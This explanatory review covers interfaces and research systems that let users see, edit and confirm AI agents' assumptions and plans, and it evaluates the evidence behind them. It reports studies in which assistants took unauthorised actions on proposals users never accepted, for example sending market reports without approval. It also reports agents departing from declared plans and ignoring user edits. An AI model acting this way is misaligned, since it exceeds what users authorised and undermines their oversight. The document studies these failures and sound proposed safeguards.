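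In one case, a note in the agent's record led a reviewer to a fault in the finished code. The agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, and noted that its new code would still apply developers' custom conversion rules. The reviewer tested this with a rule that always returns 999. The new code returned 1, so the assumption was false.

### Tests with users

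Wu hasn't tested AssumptionMiner with developers and leaves open whether it improves their decisions. The closest study tested Sidecar, a panel beside a running agent that lists choices the user's request didn't specify, along with ideas to explore. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared how 16 employees of a large technology company built web prototypes or generated short videos with and without Sidecar, with each person working once in each condition.

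Six of the 16 participants discovered an unwanted choice while the agent was still working. One of them saw that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same participant had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared. With Sidecar, participants felt more involved in the agent's work, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

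The study didn't measure whether the finished prototypes and videos were better, and each task lasted only about 15 minutes. It does suggest that a correct card can still be the wrong one to show. For example, Sidecar showed real gaps in an algorithm to a designer who doesn't write code. She had been happy to leave the algorithm to the agent, but wanted to know where it had got the spacing and font.

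## Editing assumptions and plans before they run

AssumptionMiner and Sidecar show users an agent's choices after it has made them. That can be too late if the agent has already sent an email or bought a ticket. Other systems let the user edit the agent's assumptions, its plan, or both before anything runs.

The idea of having a model write out its assumptions for the user to edit comes from *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the model had made. As the conversations grew longer, people lost track of earlier assumptions, and some asked for an undo button.

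### Three designs for one question

The researchers then built three tools on GPT-4 Turbo and gave them a table of products and requests such as "Show me the top five highly rated products by Nivea". This request is easy to get wrong because the table lists several Nivea sub-brands, which the model tended to miss, and the ratings need cleaning before they can be compared as numbers.

The first tool works like an ordinary chat. It lists its assumptions as text the user can't edit, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. A user who wants the sub-brands included has to type a follow-up request.

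The second, Stepwise, splits the task into subgoals and pairs each assumption with an action. For the subgoal of finding the right products, it might pair "Nivea products have the brand name 'Nivea'" with "keep only the rows with that name". The user can edit either before the tool writes and runs the code for that subgoal. The tool proposes the next subgoal, such as cleaning the ratings, only after that code has run.

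Phasewise, the third tool, puts all the assumptions first. It shows the columns it identifies as relevant, its assumptions about each one, and its assumptions about the final output. After the user edits these, it writes a plan in plain language, which the user can also edit. It then writes code for the whole task.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each tool and had 15 minutes per task. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that every tool failed all ten trial runs without human help. To succeed, a participant had to get two problems fixed. If someone declared a task finished too early, the experimenter gave a hint.

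| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks never completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

The differences in hints and time weren't statistically significant, and there were too few uncompleted tasks to compare. People felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat, and found it easier to correct mistakes and verify results. But they didn't find the tasks easier or feel more successful, and they felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat.

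The number of hints is the best measure of whether people caught bad assumptions. It favours Stepwise, but 18 people are too few for a conclusive result. One participant described a plausible benefit of being able to edit assumptions. When the assumptions could not be changed, this person would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

Editing also caused problems. Changing an early assumption erased any later edits, so people avoided it, and the model sometimes ignored an edited assumption. Several participants wanted to see a result before correcting anything. Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore suggest that a tool could attempt the whole task first and offer detailed editing afterwards. This suits data analysis, where a wrong first attempt does no harm. The sales manager's agent could likewise compile a list of customers before she checks its assumptions, but it shouldn't send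 the emails until she has.

### Planning together in Magentic-UI

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) applied editable plans to an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. They call the approach co-planning. If the request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the specialised agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for a new plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.

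Suppose someone asks an agent for a Surface laptop charger without saying where to buy it, and the agent plans to search Amazon. If they want to buy from Microsoft's own site, they can change that step.

While the plan runs, the agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. The user must approve any new plan. The agent can also ask the user for help, though its instructions are to try everything else first. A separate check requests approval before actions that seem irreversible.

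Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and calculation. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, and 42.6% with a simulated user that had no such plans but ran on a stronger model. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions with the first simulated user and 4.3% with the second.

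These gains are weak evidence for plan editing. The simulated user could comment on the plan, answer the agent's questions, and supply the final answer if the agent had none. The informed user, whose notes often contained the solution, supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions. Those answers alone could account for most of the 21.6-point gain. Each GAIA question also has the same correct answer no matter who asks it, so the benchmark barely tests assumptions about what a user wants.

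In a study with 12 people, seven edited plans or otherwise added their own preferences during planning. However, five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, and three were disappointed that the agent hadn't taken their changes into account.

### Later ways to edit a plan

A plan that the user approves at the start can't include choices that the agent hasn't yet come across. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets users alternate between planning and execution. The plan is in a shared document, where users assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run one step, edit its output, and revise the remaining steps. The sales manager could assign herself the step of choosing how to rank customers and leave the rest to the agent.

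In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat tool and no harder to use. Another seven used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps. Scientists have good reason to care about each step of a literature review, but a manager who wants some emails sent may be less willing to take on part of the work.

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. When the plan has to change during a run, Plover shows the current and proposed versions side by side, with a summary of the changed steps. It also displays "Derived Constraints", a short account of what the agent inferred about the user's intent. For the sales manager, this might include "top customers means highest revenue", which she could correct without studying the steps.

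Plover writes the plan at time t as

P(t) = (C(t), U(t))

where C(t) is the completed steps and U(t) is the steps still to come. A revision can change only the second part:

C(t+1) = C(t)

If the manager corrects an email address after the agent has compiled the list, the agent won't compile the list again. But if the list itself is based on a wrong assumption, the completed step can't be edited, so the agent has to add new steps that redo the work.

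Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier published tests. Plover completed 12 without help. The paper's first author then reran the other 26, making about two corrections per task. Seventeen succeeded fully, six succeeded partly and three failed. The researchers describe this result as an upper bound, since an ordinary user wouldn't know the system as well. They also didn't test whether Plover could complete any of the 26 by retrying them without corrections. Some might have succeeded that way, since 12 tasks with earlier failures had already succeeded without corrections.

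The corrections typically clarified things like which menu the agent should use, so the test provides little evidence on wrong assumptions about intent. It also did not measure whether users read the summary of inferred intent or caught mistakes in it.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, which draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask with its inputs and outputs, and an arrow shows that one subtask needs another's result. Users can edit the boxes directly, merge or split them, or describe a change in words, either for the whole plan or only for selected boxes.

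Thirteen employees of an industrial research lab used AMBIPOM and a simpler version to repair faulty plans for eight questions. They produced slightly better plans with the basic edits than with the advanced ones, although merging and splitting boxes took less mental effort than making the same changes by hand. Ten of the 13 preferred to review a plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. As they tired, participants accepted plausible results that they would have checked earlier in the session. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so fatigue may be less of a problem for someone who reviews one short plan.

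The researchers also tested how well a language model revises a plan from a written comment. On arithmetic problems, plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but 55% when it was given only the selected part to rewrite. The narrower edit left the rest of the plan unchanged, but the new part didn't always fit it. Wu had the same problem when trying to change a single assumption in a program.

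### Do people notice a bad plan?

Reviewing a plan protects users only if they can recognise its mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each person worked through six simulated everyday tasks, three with good plans and three with flawed ones. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, intervene during execution, do both or do neither. All of them reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

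The table covers the flawed plans. The middle column combines the two groups that couldn't edit, and the last column shows the group that couldn't intervene at all.

| Task | Didn't trust the plan | Correct result without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 16% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 16% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 6% | 44% |

Averaged over the three tasks, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones as often as the good ones (87% of the time), so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was sound.

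The researchers count anyone who trusted a flawed plan as having misplaced their trust. This is a little harsh for the credit card task, where the flawed plan usually worked. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. Its plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it skipped one exchange. Most people trusted the plan even though the tutorial had explained this rule.

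Letting people edit plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and it lowered the average plan quality from 3.8 to 3.6–3.7 out of 5. Their edits raised the currency plan's success rate from 0% to 10–13%, but also damaged plans that had been correct. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration.

Unlike these participants, who were checking plans for tasks someone else had written, the sales manager knows what she meant by "top", so a ranking by number of orders might immediately strike her as wrong. The preferences people added in the Magentic-UI study suggest that users can contribute this kind of knowledge. Users may be much worse at predicting whether a set of steps will work.

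Even a careful review of a plan is a limited guide to whether it will succeed. When Oota and colleagues had an AI judge score plans for simulated household tasks, the scores correlated only weakly with success, at 0.18 or less. With DeepSeek-V4, plans that the agent revised step by step scored 2.84 out of 3 and succeeded 64% of the time. A method that tried several plans and kept the best run scored 2.53 but succeeded 91% of the time, partly because it had more attempts.

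Listing assumptions separately helps less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 people who used Magentic-UI, apparently in the same sessions as the earlier study. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because of a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching.

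Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 65% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, compared with 52% for a summary with citations and 39% for a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. Many people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

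The researchers built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions and tested it with another group of 12. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original interface. A list of assumptions can apparently reassure users who don't notice that one is wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 people overseeing agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't run the check that would have exposed the hidden defect.

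### Does the agent follow the plan?

A user who corrects a mistake in a plan still needs the agent to follow the corrected version. The agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their declared steps, especially when plans were long. The exact rate is uncertain because the automatic checker agreed only modestly with two human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.31 with one reviewer and 0.34 with the other. The reviewers scored only 0.35 with each other. Since trained reviewers had trouble agreeing on whether an agent followed its plan, a user comparing the plan with a log of the agent's actions will probably struggle too.

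Software that enforces the order of the steps doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish them. On the household tasks, agents with enforced plans of nested subgoals completed every step in only 30% to 41% of cases before reaching the limit on their actions. Agents with simpler plans that they revised as they went always completed them, but this result means less because they could change the remaining steps.

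The sales manager cares less about the order of the steps than about the choices within them. An agent could follow every step of her plan in order and still rank customers by number of orders after she had changed the rule to revenue. It could also skip a step, such as opening last year's template, without affecting anything that matters to her. Oota and colleagues checked whether actions matched the declared steps, but didn't test whether agents followed a user's edits. There is much less evidence on edits, mainly complaints from Magentic-UI's users and cases where GPT-4 Turbo ignored edited assumptions.

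A developer could enforce some choices in code instead of relying on the model to follow them. If the manager picks "revenue" from a menu, the software can pass that value directly to the program that ranks the customers. This wouldn't work for a vaguer instruction, such as "make the email sound friendly."

### What "rank customers" leaves out

Even if the manager reads every line and the agent follows every step, the plan may not contain the assumptions she needs to check. Suppose it looks like this:

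1. Pull the sales records.
2. Rank customers.
3. Take the first fifty.
4. Write the emails.
5. Save them as drafts.

"Rank customers" looks complete, but it leaves open the measure, the start date and the treatment of refunds. With two options for each, the number of different ways to carry out the plan is

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

All eight fit the plan equally well, so the manager doesn't choose between them by approving it. If she has revenue in mind, she will probably read "rank customers" as "rank customers by revenue" and see nothing to correct.

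Plans from real systems have the same gap. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks for a spreadsheet of the latest research papers on computer use. Magentic-UI's plan is to use a suitable keyword to search for the papers and put their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into a file. It specifies the columns, but not how recent a paper must be to count as one of the latest, or how many to include. Two of the data analysts who used Stepwise and Phasewise noticed this kind of omission and put off making corrections because the assumptions or plan didn't explain how the model would "handle" or "calculate" something.

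The obvious remedy is to write the choice into the step, as in "Rank customers by revenue since January, after refunds," so that the manager can disagree with it. But the agent must first recognise that it is making a choice, and a plan that spells out every choice soon becomes tiring to read. Phasewise separates the assumptions from the steps, which makes them easier to find but gives the user two things to review. Another approach is to keep a separate record of each decision, as Aporia does for programmers.

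Even the most detailed plan would leave out Okoro's two email addresses, so the agent would have to ask during the run which one to use or say in the final report which one it chose.

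## Recording decisions one by one: Aporia

The sales manager may read "rank customers" without noticing that it doesn't say what to rank them by, but she can hardly miss the choice if the agent asks, "Should the ranking use revenue?" Aporia, a programming assistant released in April 2026, turns a programmer's goal into yes-or-no questions like this one. It stores each answer in a list the programmer can edit and writes tests for each answer.

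### A conference website

*Decision-Oriented Programming with APORIA* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) explains the system through an invented programmer, Nikos, who is building a website where authors submit papers to an academic conference and other researchers review them. Nikos wants to restrict who can see which details of a paper. One choice is between single-blind review, where authors don't learn who reviewed their papers, and double-blind review, where reviewers don't learn who wrote the papers either.

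If Nikos uses an ordinary coding agent, it writes a long plan that includes the sentence "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors to ensure a blind review process." Accepting a long plan is the easiest thing to do, so Nikos accepts it. He doesn't notice that the agent has chosen single-blind review, or that there were other options.

With Aporia, he types his goal into a sidebar and questions appear in his editor. He clicks on "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" and sees an argument for each answer, with links to the relevant code. The question reminds him that he wants double-blind review, so he answers yes and explains in a comment. His answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, where he can edit or revoke it later. He also adds a decision that none of the questions covered, which is that administrators can always see everything.

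Aporia writes a group of tests for each decision. In one test, a reviewer assigned to papers 2 and 3 requests the page for paper 3, and the site should show it. When Nikos is happy with the list, he presses "Implement plan". Aporia changes the code and runs the tests, and Nikos then tries out the website, using the Decision Bank as a checklist.

The example makes Aporia look a little better than it is. Aporia's question covers only what authors can see, so a plain "yes" would have left Nikos with single-blind review, just as the plan did. He got what he wanted because a short, separate question made him think about the subject and he could add a comment.

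### Questions, options and criteria

Aporia draws on an older tradition called design rationale, the practice of writing down the reasons behind design choices. Definitions vary, but in one that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, cite, a rationale consists of the problem to decide, the alternative solutions, and the arguments for and against them. A notation from 1991 calls these parts questions, options and criteria. For the sales manager, they might be:

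- Question: how should the agent rank customers?
- Options: by revenue, or by number of orders.
- Criteria: revenue picks out the largest accounts, while the number of orders picks out the most loyal buyers.

In Aporia, the options are always yes and no, and the arguments and links to code serve as the criteria. This format loses some information. If the manager answers "no" to "Should the ranking use revenue?", the agent doesn't know what to use instead unless she adds a comment. Kasibatla and colleagues chose the yes-or-no format because writing an answer to every question, as early versions required, was too much work for people in pilot studies. Seeing many questions at once also overwhelmed them, so Aporia shows five at a time. Users of Pail, an earlier assistant that also asks design questions and tracks decisions, had similar trouble with the amount of information.

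Developers have long neglected to record design rationale, largely because writing it takes work. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which developers' reasons included not knowing about the practice, having no time or budget, and lacking a suitable tool. Aporia's agent does most of the writing by drafting the question and the arguments, and the programmer creates the record with a click.

### Fourteen programmers

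Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia with Claude Code, which mainly communicates through plans and only occasionally asks questions. Fourteen programmers, six professionals and eight students, did one 25-minute task with each tool. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the differences can't be due to the model. One task was to add access rules like those Nikos wanted. The other was to give administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers instead of a box for typing a name. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks.

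Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in reply to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall. The first figure mostly reflects Aporia's design, since it asks questions constantly. The second is more informative, but for Aporia it includes every click on "yes", and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the questions. For Claude Code, the researchers had to divide people's messages into decisions by hand.

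Still, nine of the 14 participants said that Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered, and one thought they would otherwise have missed at least five decisions. Four found some of the questions irrelevant. The supporting evidence also swayed at least one participant, who would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code already had one.

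### Comparing what people said with what the code did

More decisions are useful only if they give people a better idea of what their program does. To test this, Kasibatla and colleagues asked participants after each task to describe the rules they had implemented, without looking at the code or the website. They turned each description into a grid and made a second grid from the code. For the access task, each cell paired one kind of user with one kind of information.

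Participant P12 wrote that administrators can see everything, that authors can see everything except pending reviews, that reviewers can't see authors' names but can see other reviewers' submissions, and that unrelated users can see nothing. The table combines the two grids, with P12's description first and the code's behaviour second.

| | Administrators | Authors | Reviewers | Unrelated users |
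|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper (PDF) | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Status | yes / yes | yes / yes | not described / yes | no / no |
| Authors' names | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Reviewers' names | yes / yes | yes / yes | not described / yes | no / no |
| Reviews | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / no |

P12 described 18 of the 20 cells and got 17 right. The mistake was in the top right cell. The program didn't check who was asking for the PDF, so unrelated users could open a paper they weren't supposed to see. Kasibatla and colleagues don't say which tool P12 was using.

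When participants had used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. Participants described ten or eleven rules each, and in total roughly 7 of 153 statements were wrong with Aporia and 18 of 146 with Claude Code.

The paper's headline claim is that such mismatches were 79% less likely, or five times less likely, with Aporia. This comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order. The plain averages give a smaller difference:

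1 − 4.7 ÷ 12.1 ≈ 61%

The model's margin of error runs from 45% to 92%, so the two figures are compatible. The true margin is probably wider, because the model, as the researchers describe it, accounts for the tool, the task and the order, but not for which participant made each statement. One careless person can make several wrong statements, and a single missing check in the code can contradict more than one statement. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that treating many observations from a few people as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

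### What didn't improve

The grids also show what participants failed to mention. In the reviewer task, P3 described who could review a paper but not how the list was ranked. The code sorted reviewers alphabetically, an odd ranking that may well have been the assistant's choice. Participants left out an average of 1.71 behaviours with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.124).

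This result bears most directly on silent assumptions, because a missing description may mean that someone never knew there was a choice, whereas a wrong one shows that they had thought about the rule but misunderstood the outcome. They may also have known about the choice but not written it down. The study is too small to rule out a real improvement. The model's estimates range from 60% fewer omissions with Aporia to 12% more. Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge that finding the important decisions to ask about is an unsolved problem.

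Participants reported a similar workload with both tools, rating mental demand at 2.50 on average with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code. This is encouraging, given how many more questions they answered with Aporia.

Participants found the tests less useful than the Decision Bank, rating them 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests that either assistant wrote. One found Aporia's too long to check, and another saw the tests as a way for the agent to check itself. But five used Aporia's tests to decide what to try on the website. Aporia occasionally found flaws in its own tests but didn't fix them, to avoid changing what the user had decided, so a user who never read the tests wouldn't learn about the flaws.

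Kasibatla and colleagues also claim that Aporia gave people a more thorough understanding of their programs, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their confidence that the code matched their intent, answered detailed questions about it, and then rated their confidence again. The two ratings were significantly correlated when participants used Aporia (0.70, p = 0.005), but not when they used Claude Code. As Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, a significant correlation in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Almost identical correlations can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so the researchers would have to compare the two directly. Small samples also exaggerate correlations. In simulations with 15 people, correlations between unrelated measures that reached significance by chance were about 0.5 to 0.75.

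A high correlation wouldn't prove that people's confidence held steady, because the correlation would be 1 even if every participant's rating had dropped by one point.

The tasks were short and deliberately full of open decisions, which suits a tool that asks about them. Many participants said they would prefer Aporia for critical work or when they weren't sure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. Both tools in the study write the code for the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used a code-writing agent understood their own websites less well than people who used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. Aporia may recover some of that understanding, but nobody has tested how much.

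### Records that outlast the session

Aporia's list is designed for a single design session. Software teams have a longer-lasting format, the architecture decision record, which the software architect Michael Nygard introduced in 2011. In its original form, as Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, explain, it has four parts. The sales manager's might look like this:

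- Context: the spring campaign offers a discount to our top fifty customers.
- Decision: rank customers by revenue since January, after refunds.
- Status: accepted.
- Consequences: Lindqvist, who last bought from us a year ago, gets no offer.

The last line is especially useful because she may have a strong opinion about Lindqvist but none about start dates. Wu modelled AssumptionMiner's records on this format, but the records cover small choices that nobody would write up by hand.

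Teams usually keep these records beside the code, where the next agent can read them. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that they are the most valuable documents for agents, because code and tests can't show why someone chose an approach, but that they are also the rarest in research software. Recording everything adds expense, though. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents generally followed a project's written instructions, but longer files raised costs without necessarily improving results.

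Agents can help write the records. Krijgsman and colleagues built Sdlicit, which questions engineers about their intentions and produces decision records before anyone writes code. In a trial on a time-tracking application, its documents contained more than five times as many links to one another as those from a conventional process (85.6 against 15.8). The extra links make it easier to trace a decision back to a requirement, but they don't show that the decisions were better.

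Models can even supply the reasons for a decision. Zhou and colleagues asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to explain architecture decisions that people had made, and the models reproduced between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments. But a model can also argue convincingly for a decision that nobody made. If an agent writes one of its own assumptions into the file and marks it "accepted", later agents will take it for the user's instruction.

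### Proposals that nobody accepted

Agents that keep memories of their users already make this mistake. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, released in October 2026, audits two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the assistants remembered a proposal that the user had never accepted, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

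The main experiment uses pairs of conversations that differ in one reply. In one pair, a user mentions an invitation, and the assistant offers to accept it and all future invitations when the user's calendar is free. In the first version, the user tells it to make that the default. In the second, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept the invitation in the first version and ask the user in the second.

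The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind and measured what they call sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the assistant gets both versions right. An assistant that paid no attention to the user's reply, and acted on half of all requests at random, would score

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Four small models scored between 3% and 14%, even when given the entire conversation. In one scenario, the assistant had said it would send market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied with a question about basketball. When the user later mentioned that a report was drafted, all four models sent it.

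The proposed remedy has three parts. The first is a ledger that a language model updates after each session. Each entry records who proposed an arrangement, what it covers, the supporting dialogue, and its status: confirmed, scoped (accepted only for certain situations), pending, revised, or rejected. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them.

The second part is a gate that runs before any action with consequences, such as sending a message. The assistant's model finds the relevant ledger entry. Fixed rules then allow the action if the entry is confirmed, or require the assistant to ask the user if it is pending or rejected. If the user agreed to automatic replies only for friends from painting class, the gate should stop an automatic reply to a colleague. The third part looks up six related exchanges from the original conversations, in case the ledger has missed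 something.

The researchers tested the system with two models and five types of memory. The table shows the results for the full conversation history and for LangMem, which stores extracted memories. Unauthorised actions are those the assistant took when the user had ignored the proposal or limited it to other situations.

| Model | Memory | Sensitivity, before and after | Unauthorised actions, before and after |
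|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Full history | 6%, 56% | 51%, 13% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | LangMem | 17%, 36% | 30%, 9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Full history | 13%, 49% | 53%, 12% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | LangMem | 21%, 51% | 44%, 8% |

Sensitivity rose in all ten combinations of model and memory, and unauthorised actions fell to between 8% and 13%. But even the best combination got at least one version wrong in 44% of pairs. An unauthorised action in about one case in ten is still far too many for a user whose assistant can make purchases.

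It's also unclear how much the ledger itself contributes. In one comparison, the researchers kept the rules and the access to old conversations but removed the ledger. With a memory system called MemOS, DeepSeek-Flash's sensitivity was 27% without the ledger and 44% with it. Qwen3.8-Flash's was 36% and 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. For Qwen, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking before acting. (As with the correlations in the Aporia study, this doesn't prove that the ledger helps one model more than the other.)

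The gate also lets an action go ahead if the check itself fails to run. This avoids interrupting harmless work, but stopping would be safer for a payment or an email.

### Knowing the status and acting on it

A gate is useful because models often ignore a proposal's status even when they can read it. In another test, the researchers gave models the assistant's proposals with correct labels showing whether the user had accepted them. Sensitivity rose only to 34% for Qwen and 41% for DeepSeek, and it stayed near zero for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In a separate run, DeepSeek reached 73% with labels when it could reason before acting, which suggests that more capable models would do better.

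*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with preferences that users had withdrawn. Its system stores each belief about the user with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and a status. The system marked the withdrawn preference correctly in all ten test cases, but one model then answered only one of the ten questions correctly, and another only two. Both models got nine out of ten right when the user had replaced a preference, perhaps because they then had a new preference to follow and not just an old one to ignore.

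Deciding what counts as acceptance is harder. The Aporia paper also examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them, accepted another 2% with limits, and rejected 4%. They ignored 24% and revised 22%. For the remaining 41%, they carried on with the suggested activity without explicitly agreeing.

Suppose the sales manager's agent finishes the spring campaign and writes, "I'll rank customers by revenue from now on." She replies, "Add a line about delivery times." She has accepted this list but may not have thought about the next one. If the rule stays pending in the ledger, the agent will ask her again in the summer, which may annoy her if she thought the matter was settled. If her reply is recorded as consent, the agent's assumption becomes company policy. The researchers tested how ordinary memory systems handle replies like hers, but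 not how the ledger does.

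## What coding agents ask and report in everyday use

Aporia and the ledger are research systems, but most people use an agent as its developer ships it. Whether they hear about the agent's assumptions therefore depends largely on how the developer trained it to ask questions and report on its work. OpenAI has published rules for both. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, has a section called "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

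### OpenAI's rule on assumptions

According to the section, the model should first look for a missing detail in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. It should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as in the formula p × L > c. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help.

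OpenAI says that if someone asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention that they may have meant another Rochester. If someone asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it already knows which one they follow. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model should guess in the first case but ask in the second, when a wrong guess seems about equally harmless in both.

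In another example, a developer wants some Python code translated into JavaScript and will accept only valid code in reply, so the model can't ask anything. It assumes the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript, and says so in a comment on the first line. An agent can disclose an assumption even when it can't ask a question.

This section is only a guideline, so users and developers can override it without saying so. Two other sections, on agents that act in the world, are root-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override.

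The first says that agents have to fill in missing details because confirming every step would be impractical. It requires the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The model lists what it plans to do, including a $4,000 budget and a preference for non-stop flights, neither of which the user mentioned. The user can correct either before the model spends any money. OpenAI also wants software to store the scope as a record, with fields such as a maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it.

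The second root-level rule, which covers side effects, is that an agent still unsure what the user wants should make assumptions that would be acceptable under any plausible reading of the request. Saving the sales manager's emails as drafts follows this rule, since she can still send them if she meant that. But no single ranking of "top" customers suits both a manager who means revenue and one who means number of orders, so the agent has to weigh the downsides of each option instead.

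The guideline also lets the model take actions that are "logically necessary" for the request, as long as it tells the user what it will do. The manager's agent can't email the top customers without ranking them, so it may rank them without asking, but ranking them by revenue in particular isn't necessary. The guideline's wording covers actions, while most of the details the manager left open are about how to carry an action out.

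These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a user's mistaken claim that a folder is empty. The notes don't list any change to the rules on assumptions or autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because the document usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, as the grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%. These public tests cover only text conversations, and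 OpenAI tests agents internally, so the scores don't show how often its agents state their assumptions when they work alone.

### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 real Claude Code sessions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

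The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop. Claude sorted the stops into these groups.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain a technical point | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | The work was taking too long, stuck or excessive | 17% |
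| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

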